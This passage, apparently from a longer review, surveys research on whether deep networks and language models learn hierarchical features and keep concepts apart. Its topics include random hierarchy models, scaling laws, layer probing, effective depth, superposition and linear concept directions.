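A hierarchy in the data is not enough for a deep network to learn hierarchical features. Cagnetta and colleagues built a version of their task in which every pair, at every level, was equally common in all classes, so the hierarchy remained but single pairs carried no information about the class. Deep networks with a matching architecture stayed close to chance, even after training on over 90 percent of all possible inputs. Simple parts have to be individually correlated with the answer before a network can learn to combine them.

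It is less clear how well the formula applies to photographs. For the ten classes of CIFAR-10, Cagnetta and colleagues assumed $L = 3$ and $m$ between 5 and 15, which gives roughly 1,000 to 30,000 examples. They consider this comparable to what modern networks need. But nobody has measured $m$ or $L$ for photographs, and with $m = 15$, a fourth level would raise the estimate to about 500,000.

### A proof, and less regular grammars

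The original argument did not prove that a full deep network trained by gradient descent would succeed. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) proves that an $L$-layer convolutional network can learn the task with about $m^L$ examples under mild conditions on the rules. They trained the layers one at a time and assumed that the designer knows $s$, so each filter covers exactly one group of symbols. Their theorem does not cover the usual practice of training all layers together, or prove that shallow networks must fail.

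Because the network in their proof can't recover the hidden symbols exactly from inputs and classes alone, it learns substitutes that preserve the distinctions the next layer needs. As with the factors discussed earlier, these distinctions need not correspond to individual units.

A network may not need backpropagation to learn the hierarchy. *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (2026) cites a finding that CLAPP, a model trained without backpropagation, also learned it with about $m^L$ examples.

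Real sentences don't divide into groups of equal length. *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics* (Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart, 2026) studies grammars in which each symbol has $m_2$ expansions into pairs and $m_3$ into triples. The learner has to work out which symbols belong together, because $abc$ might be a single triple, or the pair $ab$ followed by the start of another group. The paper proposes an algorithm that measures how strongly every adjacent pair and triple correlates with the class. With a large vocabulary, true pairs stand out from accidental ones, and subtracting the true pairs' influence reveals the true triples.

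If a symbol expands into a pair with probability $p_2$, the algorithm needs about

$$P^* \simeq v\, m_3\, m_2^{L-1}\left(\frac{2}{p_2^2}\right)^{L-1}$$

examples. The learning curves of convolutional networks and transformers with different vocabulary sizes nearly coincided once Parley and colleagues divided the number of examples by this prediction. The formula predicts how the requirement grows but not its absolute size. With three levels, a network designed around pairs and triples needed far less data than a transformer. The grammar also keeps every symbol at the same depth, which real grammar does not.

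### Learning from the next token

Language models have no class labels to learn from. *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired* (Cagnetta and Wyart, 2024) adapts the model to this case by hiding the last token of each string and training networks to predict it. The useful correlations are then between the hidden token and earlier groups of tokens. These correlations weaken with distance in the tree, because more random choices separate the tokens.

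The 65,536-input example is impossible to learn in this form. It contains every string equally often, so the first seven tokens reveal nothing about the eighth. Prediction requires that some strings never occur, which means $m < v^{s-1}$. In that case, the number of examples needed to detect correlations within a subtree of $\ell$ levels is

$$P_\ell = \frac{v\, m^{2\ell-1}}{1 - m/v^{s-1}}.$$

One experiment used $v = 32$, $m = 8$, $s = 2$ and $L = 3$. By the formula, a network needs about 340 training examples to learn the first level, 22,000 for the second and 1.4 million for the third. Learning these levels lets it use the previous 1, 3 and 7 tokens. The loss of transformers fell in steps near the predicted training set sizes, and the activations of convolutional networks stopped depending on lower-level choices at about the same sizes. Networks trained to predict tokens need more data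 for each higher level, whereas those trained on class labels learn all the levels at around the same number of examples.

In *How Transformers Learn Structured Data*, Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern during training. Transformers trained on tree-structured sequences learned short-range correlations first and longer-range ones later.

Real learning curves are usually smooth. In *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025) made some expansions common and most rare, like words in a text. A classifier then learned the common ones first, and after a long initial phase its error fell gradually as a power of the number of examples. For next-token prediction, the uneven frequencies did not change the overall exponent, which depends on the tree. In *Scaling Laws and Representation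 Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*, Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues (2025) found that convolutional networks improved faster with data than transformers, because their local filters and shared weights match the structure of the tree.

### Does real text behave this way?

Cagnetta and Wyart conjectured that the link between the amount of training data and the length of context a model can use holds beyond their artificial language. In lines from Shakespeare, they found that correlations between characters fall off with distance $t$ roughly as $t^{-1.4}$. Sampling error falls with dataset size $P$ as $P^{-1/2}$, so the longest distance at which correlations can be detected should grow as $P^{1/2.8}$. Doubling the usable context should then take about seven times as much data. They trained small transformers with different context lengths on these lines. Each stopped improving beyond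 a certain dataset size, and that size grew with context length at about the predicted rate. Wikipedia articles gave similar results.

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, turned this idea into a prediction of how fast the loss falls. Suppose correlations between tokens decay with distance $n$ as $n^{-\beta}$, and the uncertainty about the next token approaches its limit as $n^{-\gamma}$ when the context gets longer. With $P$ training tokens, a model can use a context of about $n^* \propto P^{1/(2\beta)}$. Substituting this into the second relation gives

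$$\text{loss} - \text{limit} \propto P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}.$$

| Text | $\gamma$ | $\beta$ | Predicted exponent | Fall in excess loss with ten times the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories (written by language models) | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 | 35% |
| WikiText (Wikipedia articles) | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 | 28% |

Transformers trained from scratch on each dataset improved at rates consistent with these predictions. This is impressive for a formula with no parameters fitted to the learning curve, but the test was not completely independent, because the researchers estimated $\gamma$ from the losses of trained models. They did this because counting long contexts directly is infeasible, and different architectures gave similar values. The estimate of $\beta$ for WikiText is uncertain, at 0.94 ± 0.16. The experiments covered useful contexts of only a few tens of tokens, far fewer than modern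 language models can use.

The formula would also apply to any text with the same two rates of decay, whether or not the text had a tree structure, provided that the network quickly learns to use whatever context is available. And power laws can appear without either kind of decay in the data. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) found them in transformers that predicted random walks on graphs, where the correlations had no power-law structure. Correctly predicting the learning curve is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned a hierarchy. Cagnetta and Wyart themselves cite experiments in which the training data fitted both a hierarchical and a non-hierarchical grammar, and transformers did not consistently learn the hierarchical one.

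In *What's in a Tree?*, Das, Cagnetta and colleagues (2026) tested tree structure more directly by training tree-shaped language models. Each layer transforms single vectors or merges neighbouring ones, roughly halving their number, until a few vectors summarise the context. On TinyStories, these models predicted the next token about as well as the best transformers for contexts of up to about eight tokens, but worse for longer ones. Das and colleagues note that poor training methods could explain the gap. Their standard model also uses the same tree for every sentence, regardless of where its phrases begin and end, so the results don't show whether grammatical trees would help.

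### Broad distinctions before fine ones

The Random Hierarchy Model concerns wholes and their parts. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) studies how networks learn taxonomies. It uses linear networks, which only multiply the input by a series of weight matrices, so that the equations of learning can be solved exactly.

Suppose a network learns to list the properties of a sparrow, a trout, an oak and a daisy. All four grow, the two animals move, and the two plants have roots. Only the sparrow flies, only the trout swims, only the oak has bark and only the daisy has petals. A singular value decomposition splits this table of items and properties into separate patterns, each with a strength $\sigma$. The pattern common to all four items has strength $\sqrt{7} \approx 2.65$, and the pattern that separates animals from plants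 has strength $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$. The patterns that separate sparrow from trout and oak from daisy each have strength 1.

If the network has one hidden layer and starts with small, balanced weights, the strength $u$ of each pattern in its output follows

$$\frac{du}{dt} = 2u(\sigma - u).$$

The factor $u$ appears because each layer's weights grow at a rate proportional to the other's. Growth is slow at first and then accelerates, and stronger patterns are learned sooner. Starting from $u = 0.001$, the network has half learned the common pattern at time 1.5, the difference between animals and plants at 2.2, and the finer differences at 3.5, so for a while it represents a sparrow and a trout as the same generic animal.

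Without a hidden layer, the equation is $du/dt = \sigma - u$, and the network is halfway through learning each pattern at the same time, about $t = 0.7$. So the hidden layer produces the order of learning, even though it doesn't let a linear network compute anything new. The order depends on the strengths of the patterns, and broad distinctions are stronger here because more items and properties share them.

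This order runs from general to specific, whereas Cagnetta and Wyart's networks started with small groups of neighbouring tokens. The results are compatible because the first concerns how networks learn categories of things, while the second concerns how they learn parts. The linear theory describes when a network learns a distinction, not which layer represents it, so it gives no reason to expect broad categories in later layers.

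### Does abstraction also need varied data?

*Absolute abstraction* (Orientale Caputo, Seiffert and colleagues, 2024; revised March 2026) argues that an abstract representation requires broad training data as well as depth. By analogy, zoologists who have classified the animals of one continent and then discover another may need a new, very general feature to describe the larger set. If their notebook has a fixed size, they must drop some fine distinctions.

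The paper represents each item by $n$ yes-or-no features, ordered from the most general to the most detailed, and expands the data in three steps:

1. Add a new most general feature, which is on or off with equal probability and independent of the others.
2. Move some probability to the state in which every feature is off, so that the entropy returns to its original value.
3. Drop the most detailed feature.

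Repeating these steps leads to the same final distribution from any starting point. It is closely related to the Hierarchical Feature Model, in which the probability of a state $s$ is

$$h(s) = \frac{e^{-g\, m_s}}{Z},$$

where $m_s$ is the position of the most detailed feature that is on, $g$ is a constant and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. With three features and $g = \ln 2$, the state 000 has a probability of 0.4 and 100 has 0.2. The states 010 and 110 have 0.1 each, and the four states with the third feature on have 0.05 each. If the third feature is on, the first two are as unpredictable as fair coins. Dropping details without ever adding a general feature would not lead to this distribution. The probability would collapse onto a single state or spread evenly over all of them.

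To test the theory, Orientale Caputo and colleagues trained deep belief networks, an older kind of generative model, on increasingly varied sets of small images, starting with handwritten digits and adding letters, clothing and photographs. The activations generally came closer to the Hierarchical Feature Model in deeper layers and with broader data. But within a given layer, the match improved as the data became broader and then got worse. In autoencoders with 12 hidden features, more layers and more varied data both improved the match.

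The theory's definition of abstraction is questionable, because it depends only on how often each combination of features occurs and not on what the features mean. A random number generator that followed the formula would count as perfectly abstract but contain no information about any image. The comparison also makes a match easier by reordering the features, swapping on and off where necessary and fitting $g$. In the belief networks, the layers also mostly got narrower with depth, from 500 units in the first to 5 in the last, so the effects of depth and width are hard to separate. The autoencoders avoid this problem by keeping the number of hidden features fixed.

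## Do the layers of a language model form a hierarchy?

Researchers built levels into the artificial datasets in the previous section, but language models learn from ordinary text. The usual claim is that their earlier layers handle local and grammatical properties, such as whether "run" is a noun or a verb, while their later layers handle meaning and the prediction of the next token. These stages form a hierarchy only if the model computes its later features from its earlier ones.

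Every transformer layer adds its output to the residual stream, so two successive layers $f$ and $g$ turn a vector $x$ into

$$x + f(x) + g\big(x + f(x)\big).$$

If a layer $g$ builds on what an earlier layer $f$ added, removing $f$ changes the output of $g$. If $g(x+f(x))$ equals $g(x)$, the two layers could run in parallel, even if a probe can decode grammar after $f$ and meaning only after $g$. Testing for a hierarchy therefore requires an intervention, such as removing $f$, because probes only show the stage at which information becomes decodable.

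### The grammar pipeline in BERT

The best-known source of the claim about stages is *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019). The paper studies BERT, a transformer that learns to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. Older language software analysed a sentence in a fixed series of steps, and Tenney and colleagues trained probes to find where in BERT the information for each step appears.

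They located each step in two ways. In the first, the probe read a weighted average of all the layers, and the learned weights gave a "centre of gravity" for the task. In the second, they trained a series of probes that each read one more layer than the last. If $\Delta_\ell$ is the improvement from adding layer $\ell$, the expected layer is

$$\frac{\sum_\ell \ell\,\Delta_\ell}{\sum_\ell \Delta_\ell}.$$

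For example, if the first layer raises accuracy from 70 to 80 percent, the second raises it to 90 and the rest add nothing, the expected layer is 1.5.

The tasks followed the traditional order: parts of speech, grammatical structure, the names of people and places, who did what to whom, and finally which expressions refer to the same thing.

However, an average layer can be misleading. If half of a task's improvement came at layer 1 and half at layer 11, its expected layer would be 6, even though the task didn't improve there. The tasks also differ in how much text they need. Neighbouring words are usually enough to determine a word's part of speech, while "she" may refer to someone in an earlier sentence, so the order of the tasks could partly reflect how far apart the relevant words are instead of how abstract the task is. Tenney and colleagues also found that BERT often revised a lower-level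 decision after higher-level information had resolved an ambiguity. In those cases meaning influenced grammar, which is the reverse of the order in a strict pipeline.

Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, re-examined this work and found no conclusive evidence for the separation into layers. Using GridLoc, a probe that also took account of token positions, training rounds and random seeds, they found stronger regularities than those based on depth. They accepted that BERT has linguistic structure but doubted that layers are the best way to describe it.

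### Middle layers often do better than the last

If abstraction increased steadily with depth, the last layer should be the best for sorting texts by topic. Skean, Arefin and colleagues tested this in *Layer by Layer* (2025) on 32 tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, including classifying, clustering and reranking texts. They used Pythia and Llama 3, which predict the next token; BERT; versions of Llama 3 adapted for tasks like these; and Mamba, which uses a running state instead of attention.

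In nearly every task, some middle layer did better than the last one. The average gain ranged from 2 to 16 percentage points, and the best layer was often about halfway through the network. The best of many layers will usually do slightly better than any particular one, so the smallest gains may not mean much, but this is unlikely to explain 16 points. The features useful for sorting texts therefore seem to become easier to extract towards the middle of the network and then harder again. Skean and colleagues suggest that the last layers become too specialised in the pretraining task.

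To explain the pattern, they measured how widely the vectors in each layer spread out. Let the rows of a matrix $Z$ be the vectors for the tokens in one prompt, and let $\lambda_i$ be the eigenvalues of the table of dot products $K = ZZ^\top$. Each eigenvalue describes how far the vectors extend along one principal direction. Dividing by the total gives shares $p_i = \lambda_i/\sum_j\lambda_j$, and the matrix-based entropy is

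$$S_\alpha(Z) = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\log\sum_i p_i^{\alpha}.$$

Skean and colleagues mostly used the limit $\alpha \to 1$, which gives the Shannon entropy of the shares, $-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$. Two perpendicular vectors of equal length have shares of 1/2 each and an entropy of 0.69 nats. If the cosine between them is 0.8, the shares are 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy is 0.33 nats. If they are parallel, the entropy is zero.

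In Pythia, this entropy dropped sharply in the middle layers. The drop was larger in bigger models and grew during training. Skean and colleagues interpret it as the model filtering out unimportant detail, and argue that middle layers do well because they balance keeping information with discarding noise. But middle layers also outperformed the last one in BERT, where the entropy stayed high throughout, and in Mamba, where it was fairly flat, so the drop in entropy can't be the whole explanation.

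Of five vision transformers, only AIM predicts the next patch of an image, much as a language model predicts the next token. Its accuracy peaked in the middle layers, where its entropy was lowest, while the other four became steadily more accurate towards their last layers. This suggests that the training objective affects which layer has the most useful representation.

Matrix-based entropy can be low even when no information has been lost, for much the same reason as with the estimators discussed earlier. If 100 tokens have perpendicular vectors of equal length, their entropy is 4.6 nats. Making one vector 100 times longer reduces it to 0.1 nats, although every token is as easy to identify as before. The drop in Pythia could therefore come from a few very large vectors rather than from filtering.

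### Where translations have similar representations

In *An approach to identify the most semantically informative deep representations*, Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues (2025) looked for layers that represent meaning by comparing sentences with their translations. The model reads each sentence separately and is not told to translate. If a layer mainly represents meaning, two English sentences with similar vectors should have Spanish translations whose vectors are also similar.

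Their measure, the information imbalance, works as follows for $N$ sentence pairs:

1. For each English sentence, find the other English sentence with the closest vector.
2. Take the Spanish translation of the first sentence and rank the other Spanish sentences by their distance from it, starting at 0.
3. Look up the rank of the neighbour's translation, average this rank over all sentences, and multiply by $2/(N-1)$.

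In symbols, $\Delta(A\to B) = \frac{2}{N-1}\langle r^B \mid r^A = 0\rangle$, where $r^A$ and $r^B$ are the ranks in the two languages. The result is 0 if closest neighbours always match and about 1 if one representation carries no information about the other. The measure can differ in the two directions. For example, a representation of shape and colour predicts neighbours in a representation of shape alone better than the reverse.

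Acevedo and colleagues applied this to sentences from books, using the vectors of the last 20 tokens before the final punctuation. They kept only the sign of each activation, which saves memory and prevents a few extreme values from dominating the way they did in the example of the very long vector.

In DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, the imbalance from English to Spanish was high in the early layers, lowest (about 0.2) between roughly 40 and 90 percent of the way through the network, and rose suddenly in the last few layers. In Llama 3.1-8B, the lowest imbalance was higher, at about 0.3, and occurred in a narrower region around 30 percent of the way through. An imbalance of 0.2 means that the neighbour's translation is on average a tenth of the way down the ranking, compared with halfway by chance, so the similarity is substantial but far from perfect.

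Names and numbers often look the same in both languages and could account for some of the agreement. But they would be available in the early layers too, where agreement was poor, so the middle layers probably represent something closer to meaning. Agreement also depends on the languages. The lowest imbalance from German to Hungarian was about 0.5. Spanish and Italian are more closely related than English and Spanish but matched less well, which Acevedo and colleagues attribute to differences in the amount of training data.

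The shared information was spread over many tokens. For sentences of 100 to 200 tokens, comparing more of the final tokens lowered DeepSeek-V3's imbalance until it levelled off near 0.05 at about 50 tokens. For sentences of 40 to 50 tokens, the imbalance was lowest at about 20 tokens and rose when earlier ones were added. Acevedo and colleagues suggest that it rose because the first tokens of a sentence can't contain information about what follows. A probe that reads only the last token would therefore miss much of what the model represents.

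The results were similar across media. The vision transformer layers that represented different pictures of the same kind of object similarly were also the ones that best matched DeepSeek-V3's representations of the pictures' captions. Images and captions did not give equal amounts of information about each other, and the difference depended on the model.

Acevedo and colleagues also measured intrinsic dimension, which is the number of independent ways in which a set of points varies locally. A curve through a room has an intrinsic dimension of 1, although each of its points has three coordinates. In DeepSeek-V3, the intrinsic dimension had two peaks of about the same height, near the start and end of the region where translations matched best, so it did not rise or fall steadily. They left the explanation to future work. This pattern would not conflict with Pythia's drop in entropy even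 if the models were the same, because that entropy describes tokens within a prompt, while intrinsic dimension here describes variation between sentences.

### A theory of three segments

In *Emergent Hierarchical Structure in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Dong and Xu (2025) offer a general explanation for such stages, the Multi-Scale Probabilistic Generation Theory. Text has structure at the level of words, sentences and whole passages, and they argue that a network compressing text to predict the next token works best by handling these levels in turn. They model a transformer as a series of information bottlenecks, divided into local, intermediate and global segments.

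The theory makes three main predictions. Every model should have two boundaries where the rate at which layers lose information about the input changes abruptly. The position of these boundaries should depend more on the model's family than on its size. Segments that compress more should also be more sensitive to noise. Zhang and colleagues say their argument for exactly two boundaries is only heuristic.

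They couldn't measure the information directly, so they combined three substitutes: how much the activations differ between adjacent layers, how much the accuracy of linguistic probes changes, and how much the attention patterns change. They then looked for peaks in the combined curve for eight Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Every model had exactly two. To see how reliable the positions were, they repeated the analysis on resampled data. For four of the models, with 95 percent intervals in brackets, the results were:

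| Model | Layers | First boundary | Second boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 32 | 10 (2 to 24) | 23 (8 to 30) |
| Llama-3-70B | 80 | 28 (3 to 62) | 55 (16 to 76) |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 40 | 2 (2 to 2) | 9 (6 to 8) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 4 (3 to 36) | 28 (12 to 45) |

Only Qwen1.5-14B had narrow intervals, and its second boundary fell outside its interval. In the other seven models, the intervals were 17 to 60 layers wide. Zhang and colleagues think the intervals are wide because the transitions are gradual. They may be right, but a transition spread over most of a network is hard to distinguish from no boundary at all. The three signals also gave different layers for the same boundary, such as 77, 55 and 28 for the second boundary in Llama-3-70B.

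The first boundary did come later in the Llama models (31 to 41 percent of the way through) than in the Qwen models (5 to 25 percent), while model size made little difference. But there are only two families, and they also differ in training data, so it is hard to attribute this to architecture. The theory is also compatible with both stable and variable boundaries. The boundaries were in similar places across the Llama models and varied widely across the Qwen models, and Zhang and colleagues count both as confirmation, because in their theory boundaries are stable only where architecture has a strong influence. They describe a better test, which is to classify a new family using some of its models and then make predictions about the others, but they haven't yet done this on a third family.

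Zhang and colleagues tested sensitivity by adding noise to one segment of layers at a time and measuring changes in the generated text, such as grammatical errors. The local segment of Llama-2-13B was 493 times as sensitive per layer as that of Qwen2.5-14B. They say that model family alone predicts this gap, but Qwen2.5-7B was more sensitive than Llama-3-70B (0.137 against 0.090). They also compared the boundaries they had found with randomly placed ones, and the test for a difference gave a p-value of 1.00 in all eight models. They say that 20 random trials were too few to detect a difference, so the experiment doesn't show that the boundaries they found are special.

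A simpler account explains the broad pattern about as well. Any language model has to turn tokens into useful vectors at the start and vectors into predictions at the end, so we should expect both ends to differ from the middle. This gives two transitions without any information bottleneck. It also avoids a problem with how the theory defines a boundary. If different prompts always produce different vectors, as they do under certain conditions by the theorem on invertible language models, every layer has the same information about the input, so the rate of loss never changes.

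### Do later layers build on earlier ones?

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) reviews studies that test how much layers depend on each other by removing or rearranging them. Lad and others found that language models tolerated skipping a layer or swapping neighbouring layers, except at the beginning and end of the network. This suggests that not every layer needs the exact result of the one before. Gromov and others removed half of a model's layers with little effect on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, but the model got worse at mathematics. Mathematics was the main exception in all of these studies, as one might expect of problems that require intermediate results.

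Csordás and colleagues therefore focused on mathematics, mostly using Llama 3.1 70B and ten school-level word problems. They skipped one layer at a time and measured how much this changed what each later layer added to the residual stream, relative to the size of that layer's usual contribution. This is the test for $f$ and $g$ described above.

Skipping a layer in the first half of the network changed the later layers' contributions considerably. Skipping one in the second half affected later layers much less, though it still affected the model's prediction. Skipping a second-half layer only for earlier tokens had almost no effect on later tokens, except for a few layers at the very top, so the other second-half layers weren't producing results that later tokens used.

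Another test, the logit lens, applies the final unembedding to the vector at an earlier layer to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. These predictions began to approach the final one around the middle of the network. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half mainly refines the current prediction. This conclusion is compatible with the finding that translations matched well far into DeepSeek-V3's second half, since information computed early can remain in the residual stream while later layers make small adjustments.

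They then asked whether harder problems use more layers. A question such as "Who is the spouse of the author of this book?" has two steps, and a model can't do the second until it has the result of the first. Questions with more steps should therefore rely on later layers. For each layer $l$, let $e_l$ be its influence on later computation. Their depth score is the weighted average

$$d = \frac{\sum_l l\,e_l}{\sum_l e_l}.$$

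The score did not increase with the number of steps in one dataset or with the difficulty of mathematics problems in another. In an arithmetic example, replacing a token's vector with an uninformative average showed that every token mattered until about the middle of the network, and that later steps of the calculation did not use later layers. The results for a two-step factual question were less clear. The study used only 20 questions at each level, and an average over all layers could miss a few layers that matter only for hard problems, so the results don't prove that such composition never happens.

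Csordás and colleagues also fitted linear maps from each layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to each layer of the deeper Qwen 2.5 14B. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the larger model spreads the same kind of computation over more layers. This is evidence against the idea that extra layers add levels of abstraction. But the same pattern would also appear if both models had the same hierarchy and the larger one took more layers to compute each level.

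There is some evidence of composition between particular layers. When Csordás and colleagues subtracted one layer's contribution from the input of each later layer, they found specific pairs of layers, not necessarily close together, in which the later layer depended on the earlier one. Some of these pairs resembled induction heads, in which one attention head uses information from an earlier head to continue a repeated sequence. So language models build some later features from earlier ones, but this is much more limited than a hierarchy in which every layer adds a level.

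Later studies suggest that the uneven use of depth is common. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) found it in Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, including versions trained to follow instructions and to reason at length, although the paper calls for better-validated measures of effective depth. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) reports a similar pattern in 26 protein models. A subset of layers did much of the useful computation, and this held for several training objectives, not only next-token prediction.

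Not all transformers behave this way, however. When Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems, later steps did use later layers. The effect was stronger in MoEUT, a transformer that reuses the same layers several times, and in models trained to predict only the answers. These observations come from only four examples.

A model can also combine intermediate results without more layers, by writing them down. In chain-of-thought reasoning, each token that the model generates becomes part of its input, so a result that first appeared at the last layer is available to the first layer at the next step.

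## Are different concepts kept apart inside language models?

Each vector in a language model's residual stream carries many properties at once, even when the model writes down its reasoning and can deal with one result at a time. When the model reads "Paris", for example, the vector for that token has to hold the city's country, language and continent, among many other properties. Researchers studying language models mostly ask whether they can change one of these properties without changing the others.

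The classical disentanglement scores can't be used to test whether language models keep concepts apart, because computing them requires a list of the true factors, which text lacks. Several also become unreliable when factors are correlated, as a city's country and language are. The ideal they measure, one coordinate per factor, is also impossible if a model represents more concepts than its vectors have coordinates.

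### More features than dimensions

A space with 2,048 dimensions has room for only 2,048 mutually perpendicular directions, but for vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. The cosine between two random directions in $d$ dimensions has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is about 0.022 when $d = 2048$. Among a hundred million random directions in this space, probably no two would have a cosine above 0.2.

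Suppose a model gives each feature a random direction and adds that direction to a $d$-dimensional vector when the feature is present. The dot product of the vector with one feature's direction then also includes a small contribution from every other active feature. If $k$ others are active at full strength, the typical error is $\sqrt{k/d}$. For $d = 2{,}048$, the error is about 0.1 with 20 other active features, but with 2,048 it is 1, as large as the signal. The scheme therefore works only if few features are active at once. This is plausible for text, since most passages have nothing to do with any particular topic, such as chess or Japan.

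A network uses superposition when it stores more features than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks can learn to do this. In one experiment, a network compressed five features of differing importance into two dimensions and reconstructed them, with a ReLU at the output. When the features were usually active, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When each feature was inactive 80 percent of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five, as the corners of a pentagon.

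The pentagon shows how features interfere with each other. Neighbouring directions have a cosine of 0.31, and the others have a cosine of −0.81. If one feature is active with strength 1, the dot products for its two neighbours are 0.31, although they should be zero. The ReLU removes the negative values, and subtracting 0.31 beforehand would also remove the two values of 0.31. But if two features that aren't neighbours are active together, each gives a dot product of only 0.19, while the inactive feature between them gives 0.62. The network gets such cases badly wrong, which is tolerable only because they are rare.

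Elhage and colleagues also found that a network could compute absolute values of features stored in superposition. They considered it "very unclear" what to generalise from their models to real networks. The evidence from language models is less direct. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that many features found along directions in activation space have a more consistent meaning than individual neurons do. We would expect this under superposition, but it could also happen in a model that has no more features than dimensions, if the features' directions don't line up with individual neurons.

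### Concepts as directions

Elhage and colleagues relied on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that concepts correspond to directions in activation space. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, pointed out that people use it to mean at least three things: that word pairs such as "king" and "queen" all differ along the same direction, that a linear probe can read the concept, and that adding a vector can change it. They worked out how these claims relate at a model's final layer.

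A concept here is a feature of the output that one can change while leaving the rest the same. Changing male to female turns "king" into "queen" and the French "roi" into "reine". Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values is possible. Gender and the choice between English and French are separable, because these four words cover all the combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not separable, because a word can't become French and Russian at once.

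Let $\lambda(x)$ be the final vector for a context $x$ and $\gamma(y)$ the unembedding vector of word $y$, so that the word's logit is $\lambda(x)\cdot\gamma(y)$. Let $\bar\gamma_W$ be the direction in which word pairs differ when only concept $W$ changes. A vector $\bar\lambda_W$ that changes $W$ and nothing else must satisfy

$$\bar\lambda_W\cdot\bar\gamma_W > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \bar\lambda_W\cdot\bar\gamma_Z = 0$$

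for every concept $Z$ that is causally separable from $W$. Adding it to a context's vector makes "queen" more likely relative to "king" but leaves the odds between "roi" and "king" unchanged.

The two vectors $\bar\lambda_W$ and $\bar\gamma_W$ generally point in different directions. Imagine a model with two dimensions and four words:

| Word | Unembedding | Change in logit after adding (1, 0) | Change after adding (1, −1) |
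|---|---|---|---|
| king | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| queen | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| roi | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| reine | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 |

Here the gender direction is (1, 0) and the language direction is (1, 1). Adding the gender direction to the context makes both female words and French words more likely. Adding (1, −1) instead changes only the gender.

The gender and language directions are 45 degrees apart in this example, but by Roeder and colleagues' theorem, another model could make the same predictions with a different angle. Park and colleagues therefore looked for a way of measuring angles that makes causally separable concepts perpendicular, which they call a causal inner product. They assumed that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, the values of separable concepts are independent. Knowing that a word is French, for example, says little about whether it refers to a man or a woman.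 This leads to

$$\langle\gamma,\gamma'\rangle_C = \gamma^\top\,\text{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\,\gamma',$$

where $\text{Cov}(\gamma)$ is the covariance of the unembeddings over the whole vocabulary. It amounts to whitening the unembeddings, which means transforming them so that they vary equally in all directions, and then taking the ordinary dot product. In the four-word example,

$$\text{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & -4\\ -4 & 8\end{pmatrix},$$

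so the inner product of the gender and language directions is $4 - 4 = 0$. Multiplying the gender direction by the same matrix gives (4, −4), which is the steering direction from the table, four times as long. The assumptions actually allow a whole family of inner products, and Park and colleagues had no principle for choosing among them, so they picked the simplest.

They tested this on LLaMA-2-7B with 27 concepts, including verb forms, gender, capital cities and pairs of languages. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its part, the word pairs lined up with a common direction much better than random pairs did. Adding the steering vector for gender after "Long live the" changed the most likely next word from "king" to "queen", but did not affect the choice between "king" and "King".

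Most pairs of concepts were also nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product, but this is weaker evidence. LLaMA-2-7B has 4,096 dimensions, and random directions in that space typically have a cosine of 0.016, so chance alone would make most pairs nearly perpendicular. A LessWrong post, *intricacies of feature geometry in large language models*, also objects that whitening makes concepts perpendicular even when they shouldn't be. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) nonetheless treats inner products near zero as a sign that concepts are approximately separable. The exceptions that Park and colleagues found are more informative, because verb forms overlapped with other verb forms and language pairs with other language pairs.

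Defining a concept by word pairs also has limits. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) notes that a concept like truthfulness has no such pairs, and that one pair can illustrate several concepts. According to *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026), the linear representation hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ on which representations count as the same. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) finds that a substantial share of research assumes the hypothesis to justify using linear tools such as probes.

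Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, found that a single vector could not fully describe how a change of context moved words' representations in the 23 models they tested. They compared the vectors of about 1,000 words in a neutral prompt with the same words' vectors in prompts about, for example, typical situations or feelings. Each word's vector moved in its own direction and by its own amount, and the directions varied more for abstract words than for concrete ones. The main direction of variation accounted for only 7 to 15 percent of the total.

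Hu and colleagues conclude that no single vector captures the change, but in their measurements different words still moved in broadly similar directions. By their measure of spread, a typical word moved in a direction 38 to 50 degrees from the average direction, compared with 90 degrees for random directions. They also call steering with a single vector a useful approximation.

### Changing a city's country but not its language

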